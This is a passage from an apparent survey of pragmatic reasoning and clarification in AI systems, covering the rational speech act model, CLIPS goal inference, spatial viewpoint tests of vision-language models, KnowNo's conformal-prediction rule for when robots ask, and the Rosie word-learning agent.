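In the "blue" column, the blue square has 1/2 and the blue circle has 1/3. The pragmatic listener scales these values to sum to 1, which gives the square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4.

The result depends on both α and the prior probabilities. If α is 4, the speaker almost always chooses the most informative word, and the probability of the blue square rises to 0.89. If α stays at 1 but the circle was initially twice as likely as either square, the circle becomes the more likely referent, with a probability of 0.57. In most of the signalling games, the receivers did not infer why the sender had chosen a signal.

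### How far people reason this way

Frank and Goodman tested the model online. Each participant saw one display and one word, and bet on which object the speaker meant. The model's predictions had a 0.99 correlation with the bets.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, found that only about 17% of the trials resembled the "blue" example, where reasoning about the speaker points to one object. In about a third, the word fitted just one object anyway, and in about 40%, reasoning could not have helped. A model that gets the easy trials right and divides its guesses among the possible objects in the unsolvable ones will correlate well with people, however it handles the rest.

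A replication that Sikos and colleagues describe used only the informative kind of display. One display had a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, so the green circle is the pragmatic answer to both "green" and "circle". Other participants, who did not know which word the speaker had used, had judged the green circle the object a speaker was least likely to mention (12%) and the blue circle the most likely (58%). The last two columns of the table use those judgements as P(s), with α = 1. Unlike the literal listener in the formula, the one in the table also uses P(s), but it doesn't consider why the speaker chose the word.

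| Word | People who chose the green circle | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | 64% | 29% | 38% |
| "circle" | 35% | 17% | 24% |

People chose the pragmatic answer more often than either model predicts, so some of them were probably reasoning about the speaker. But after "circle" most still chose the object that stood out, as the rational speech act model predicts. In three experiments of their own, Sikos and colleagues found only modest signs of pragmatic reasoning, and the rational speech act model fitted people's choices no better than a model of a literal listener who knew which objects stood out.

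People have little reason to think hard about a stranger they can't see when she says only one word. During a shared task, a listener has much better evidence of the goal behind an instruction, because he can see what the speaker is doing.

### Combining words with actions

Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that uses both. Their method, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a goal, works out a plan for herself and the assistant together, starts carrying out her part, and now and then mentions a piece of the plan aloud. The assistant reasons backwards from what it observes. In simplified form,

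P(goal | path, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(path | goal) × P(words | goal)

For the path, CLIPS assumes that people usually take efficient steps. The probability of a step is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the effort needed to reach the goal through that step and β measures how reliably the person avoids wasted effort.

Suppose a woman is in a corridor with a locked red door at the left end and a locked blue door at the right end. The assistant is standing next to a red key and a blue key. She takes three steps to the left and says "can you pass me that?" Her words alone make the two keys equally likely. But a step to the left leaves her two steps closer to the red door, and two steps farther from the blue one, than a step to the right would. With β at 0.5, she would step left 73% of the time if she wanted the red door and 27% of the time if she wanted the blue one. Three such steps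 make the red door about 20 times as likely as the blue one, so the assistant can be 95% sure that she means the red key.

If she had asked for "the blue one", the last factor in the formula would have counted heavily against the red key. To compute this factor, CLIPS picks out the important steps of a possible plan, such as the assistant handing over a certain key, and writes a few of them as a formal command. A language model then estimates how likely a person would be to phrase that command in the words she used.

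The assistant then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it still considers possible, so it can help before it is sure of the goal. In one test, a person asked it to unlock a red door when there were two, and it chose the one that led to both of the gems she might have wanted.

Tan and colleagues' CLIPS counts only the person's actions as evidence. If the assistant treated its own behaviour as part of her plan, it might take the fact that it hadn't moved yet as a sign that she didn't need help.

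The main test had 30 puzzles on a grid with coloured keys, matching doors, and four gems, one of which was the person's goal. In one puzzle, she asked for "the red key" when there were three red keys. In another, she said "this" door when two were equally close to her. A hundred people each judged 15 of the puzzles. The table shows how much probability each method gave to the true goal, how many of its chosen actions were right, and how closely its judgements about goals correlated with people's.

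| Method | Probability of the true goal | Chosen actions that were right | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.93 |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | 0.10 |

Guessing would score 0.25. Some puzzles did not contain enough evidence to identify the goal, so no method could reach 1. The person's path alone gave the assistant very little information, but adding it to the words raised the score from 0.55 to 0.74.

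GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, did barely better than guessing. It received the rules and the last frame of the animation that people had watched, and Tan and colleagues suspect that it struggled with the spatial planning. It is far too old to represent current models.

In a second test in a simulated home, the person put three plates on a table and asked for "the forks and knives", so the assistant had to infer that she wanted three of each. On tasks like this, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

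### When the model of the speaker is wrong

CLIPS takes a lot of computation because, for every possible goal, it has to plan and then score the commands the person might have given. This is easy with four gems, but in a kitchen where someone might want any combination of 20 objects, there are more than a million goals. Tan and colleagues suggest sampling the likely goals instead, which would make the method practical in larger settings but could miss an unusual request.

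A more basic difficulty is that the inference is only as reliable as its assumptions about the speaker. If the woman in the corridor had gone left to put down a box before heading for the blue door, the assistant would have been 95% sure of the wrong key. The tests favored CLIPS in this respect, because when Tan and colleagues measured how quickly the assistant's help got the person to her goal, they simulated a person who followed the sort of joint plan that CLIPS assumes.

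The rational speech act model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the speaker picks a true word at random, without considering what the listener will think. She then says "blue" as often for the blue circle as for the blue square. A listener who assumes her α is 4 will be 89% sure she means the square, but will be right only half the time. Real speakers do fall short like this. In the experiments that Wasow reports, they often said just "bat" when the listener could see two kinds of bat.

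People seem to take a speaker's reasoning ability into account. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* compares how people interpret the same kind of message from a child and from an adult, and finds that their beliefs about the speaker's reasoning affect their interpretation. An assistant could do the same by treating α as unknown and estimating it for each person. CLIPS already treats β similarly, as uncertain.

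### Whose left?

Spatial words make a speaker's goal hard to infer, because she may not realise she has chosen a viewpoint. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ball near a car. The ball can correctly be described as behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car from the viewpoint of a woman standing nearby, and to the right of the car from the car's own viewpoint.

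Languages also differ in how they assign a front to objects that lack one, such as balls. English speakers treat the side of a ball nearest them as its front, while Hausa speakers usually choose the far side, as if the ball were facing the same way they are. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, avoid the problem by using only directions like north and south.

Lee and colleagues used a test called COMFORT to ask nine vision-language models yes-or-no questions about computer-generated pictures in which a ball moved around a car, a sofa or another object with a clear front. When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, six of the models tended to answer from the camera's. English speakers generally do the same, so this isn't a mistake. When the question specified the camera's viewpoint, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time, but when it specified the viewpoint of the car or of a woman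 in the picture, every model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also tested GPT-4o in 109 languages. It applied the English convention to Hausa and Tamil, whose speakers prefer others, although the machine-translated questions may have contributed to this.

Newer models still have trouble. In *FrameEvidence*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked models where one object was relative to another from a camera's viewpoint, from an object's viewpoint, and along a fixed direction in the scene. GPT-5.6 did best, getting all three right for 5 of 48 arrangements, while Claude Fable 5.1 got at most 3. Guessing would get less than one on average. One person who answered a sample of the questions got 98% of them right.

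Those scores probably understate what the models can do. Luo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 at low reasoning effort and allowed Claude only 32 tokens of output, which leaves almost no room to work through a change of viewpoint. The questions also required combining several photographs, and a model had to get all three right to pass an arrangement. A model that was right half the time on each question, independently, would pass only one arrangement in eight. But robots often have to respond quickly too. *LeRF* (2026) also reports that models often fall back on the camera's viewpoint when the question calls for another. It addresses this by training a model to mark the other viewer's position and direction before answering.

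In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried a related remedy on a simulated robot that had to obey instructions like "find the plant right of the sofa". They trained a small vision-language model to describe each scene from both its own viewpoint and the reference object's, and ran ten trials of each case.

| Reference object | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Table, no front | 100% | 100% |
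| Sofa facing the robot | 0% | 100% |
| Chair facing the robot | 20% | 100% |
| Person facing the robot | 20% | 40% |
| Chair facing left | 100% | 80% |
| Wheelchair facing away | 100% | 50% |

Average success rose from 57% to 78%. However, when the reference object had a front, the researchers counted only that object's own right as correct, even though the instruction didn't specify a viewpoint. Many English speakers would have meant the right side from their own viewpoint, and by that standard the untrained model's 0% with the sofa would have been a good score. The training taught the model to work out the sofa's viewpoint, which is useful, but it doesn't help a robot decide which viewpoint the speaker meant. Sometimes the robot can't tell from the scene and has to ask.

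### Deciding when to ask

A robot will sometimes do damage if it never asks for clarification, but it becomes a nuisance if it asks about everything. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Only the plastic bowl is safe to microwave.

In the KnowNo system, a language model lists four things the robot might do next, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The language model assigns each option a probability, and the robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If only one is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose among those that remain.

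The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The researchers collect 400 example situations in which they know the right option, and give each one a score:

score = 1 − probability the language model gave to the right option

A high score means that the model gave the right answer a low probability. To be right 85% of the time, the basic method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, called q̂. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. If q̂ is 0.7, the cut-off is 0.3. A robot that gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.35 will ask which one to use, because both options pass, but it won't ask if it gives them 0.85 and 0.1.

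This works because a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, and in at least 341 of the 401 possible places the right option is kept. The language model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options whatever they were, the robot still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it had to ask in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

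The table shows results with real robots. In the first task, the robot sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which it knew. In the second, it moved or threw away things in an office kitchen.

| Task | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, with KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, never asking | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
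| Kitchen, with KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, never asking | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing a plan but needed a lot of help. A simpler method needed even more help to reach the same accuracy, with the robot asking questions in 81% of the kitchen trials. The robot also completed fewer kitchen tasks than it planned correctly, because KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of plan and the arm can still fail.

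The guarantee also assumes that the robot has recognised the objects correctly and that the person gives the right answer. If the vision system labels the metal bowl as plastic, the robot may be certain of a wrong choice and therefore not ask. *LBAP* (2024) adds a check on whether each option is feasible, so that the robot's confidence better matches its chance of success.

The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. A robot that meets an 85% target may still choose the wrong option in up to 15% of cases, and those could be the ones with the metal bowl. It would make more sense for the robot to ask whenever the chance of a mistake, multiplied by its harm, outweighs the inconvenience of a question. A robot that is 90% sure which mug someone wants should probably just bring it, but it should ask if it is only 90% sure which bowl to put in the microwave.

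CLIPS has the opposite limitation. It can weigh the costs of different actions, but it can't ask questions. Tan and colleagues point out that to ask them, it would have to plan ahead for what an answer might reveal.

### Recent systems that ask or look

Without special prompting or training, vision-language models seem to ask too few questions. *CLARA* (2026) reports that they overestimate how well they understand vague commands, and that the results are often drastically different from what the person wanted. When the researchers' system asked targeted questions first, its results were more consistent and matched people's intentions better. The researchers have not yet extended the system to robots in changing surroundings.

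Several recent systems let the robot ask about unclear instructions. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) uses a vision-language model to detect the ambiguity and talk with the user, and a separate network to move the arm once the instruction is clear. It was tested on 11 real-world tasks. In *Take That for Me* (2025), the robot interprets words like "that" when the object is out of its view, and asks only if it can't identify the object by other means. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes an agent that learned to ask questions by training on requests with details deliberately left out.

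Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, argue that a robot choosing a question should consider how easily a person can answer it, as well as how much the answer would narrow things down. Suppose there are four similar cups, two teal and two turquoise, and one of the four has a handle. Asking about the colour splits them evenly, so a reliable answer gives one bit of information, while asking about the handle gives only 0.81 bits. But if people confuse teal with turquoise 20% of the time, the colour question gives just 0.28 bits, which makes the handle question much better.

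Sometimes the robot can resolve an ambiguous instruction by exploring instead of asking the person. In *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the robot responds to remarks like "I'm thirsty" by searching an unfamiliar room for things that would help, such as cups or drinks. Exploring wouldn't have helped with the two bowls, because the robot could already see them.

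### Learning words by asking

The systems above already have meanings for the words they ask about, but an older agent asked questions to learn what words meant. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025; first published more than a decade earlier) describes this agent, a robot arm at a table with coloured foam blocks. It ran on Soar, a symbolic system with hand-written rules. It could pick things up, put them down, point and parse English sentences, but it started with no meanings for words like "orange", "left of" or "store".

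When the teacher said "store the orange triangle", the agent first asked what kind of word "orange" was, and learned that it was a colour. It then asked for the goal of "store". The teacher said the goal was for the triangle to be in the pantry. The agent did not know "in", so it asked for an example before going back to "store". Finally, it asked for the steps one at a time, carried them out, and afterwards determined which ones the goal had required.

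This took remarkably few examples.

| Kind of word | Examples needed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1 per word | 100% |
| Sizes | 1.5 per word | 100% |
| Shapes | 12.9 per word | 96% |
| Prepositions | 3.2 per word | 94% |
| Verbs | 1.3 per type of command | 100% |

After two examples of moving one thing to the right of another, the agent could carry out all 64 such commands that its blocks and locations allowed.

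Part of the speed came from the teacher's answers. Someone who only watches other people use the word "orange" has to work out whether it refers to colour, shape or size, a small version of Quine's problem, whereas the agent could ask. The rest came from the designers, who had given the agent a grammar and separate ways of measuring colour, size and shape. The experiment therefore shows how useful questions are to a learner that already has a lot of structure, but not how much of that structure it needed.

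A later version, called Rosie, also used context to avoid unnecessary questions. In Mohan, Mininger and Laird (2016), *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents*, the form of an expression determined which objects Rosie considered. For "it", Rosie considered only objects that had come up in the current conversation. For "this cylinder", it also considered objects that the teacher had recently pointed at or that Rosie had recently used. For "the cylinder", it considered everything in view. It then ruled out objects that didn't fit the description or the task. For example, "open it" could only mean the stove or the pantry. If several equally good candidates were left, Rosie asked which one was meant.

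Rosie received 25 instructions in scenes with increasing numbers of distractors. It asked the most questions when it used vision alone, and it asked more as distractors were added. Knowledge of the task reduced the number of questions. When Rosie could remember what had recently come to its attention, it asked the same number of questions regardless of how many distractors there were. Every version eventually found the right object, so context here saved the teacher effort but did not make the agent more accurate.

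Rosie also stored the answers. After it learned that "move the green object to the table" means putting the object on the table, it needed one exchange to carry out such a command. A version without that memory needed three because it asked about the missing detail every time.

Viewpoint was a problem for the original agent too. It learned "left of" only from its teacher's viewpoint. To follow instructions from someone on the far side of the table, it would have needed a new camera position or new lessons.
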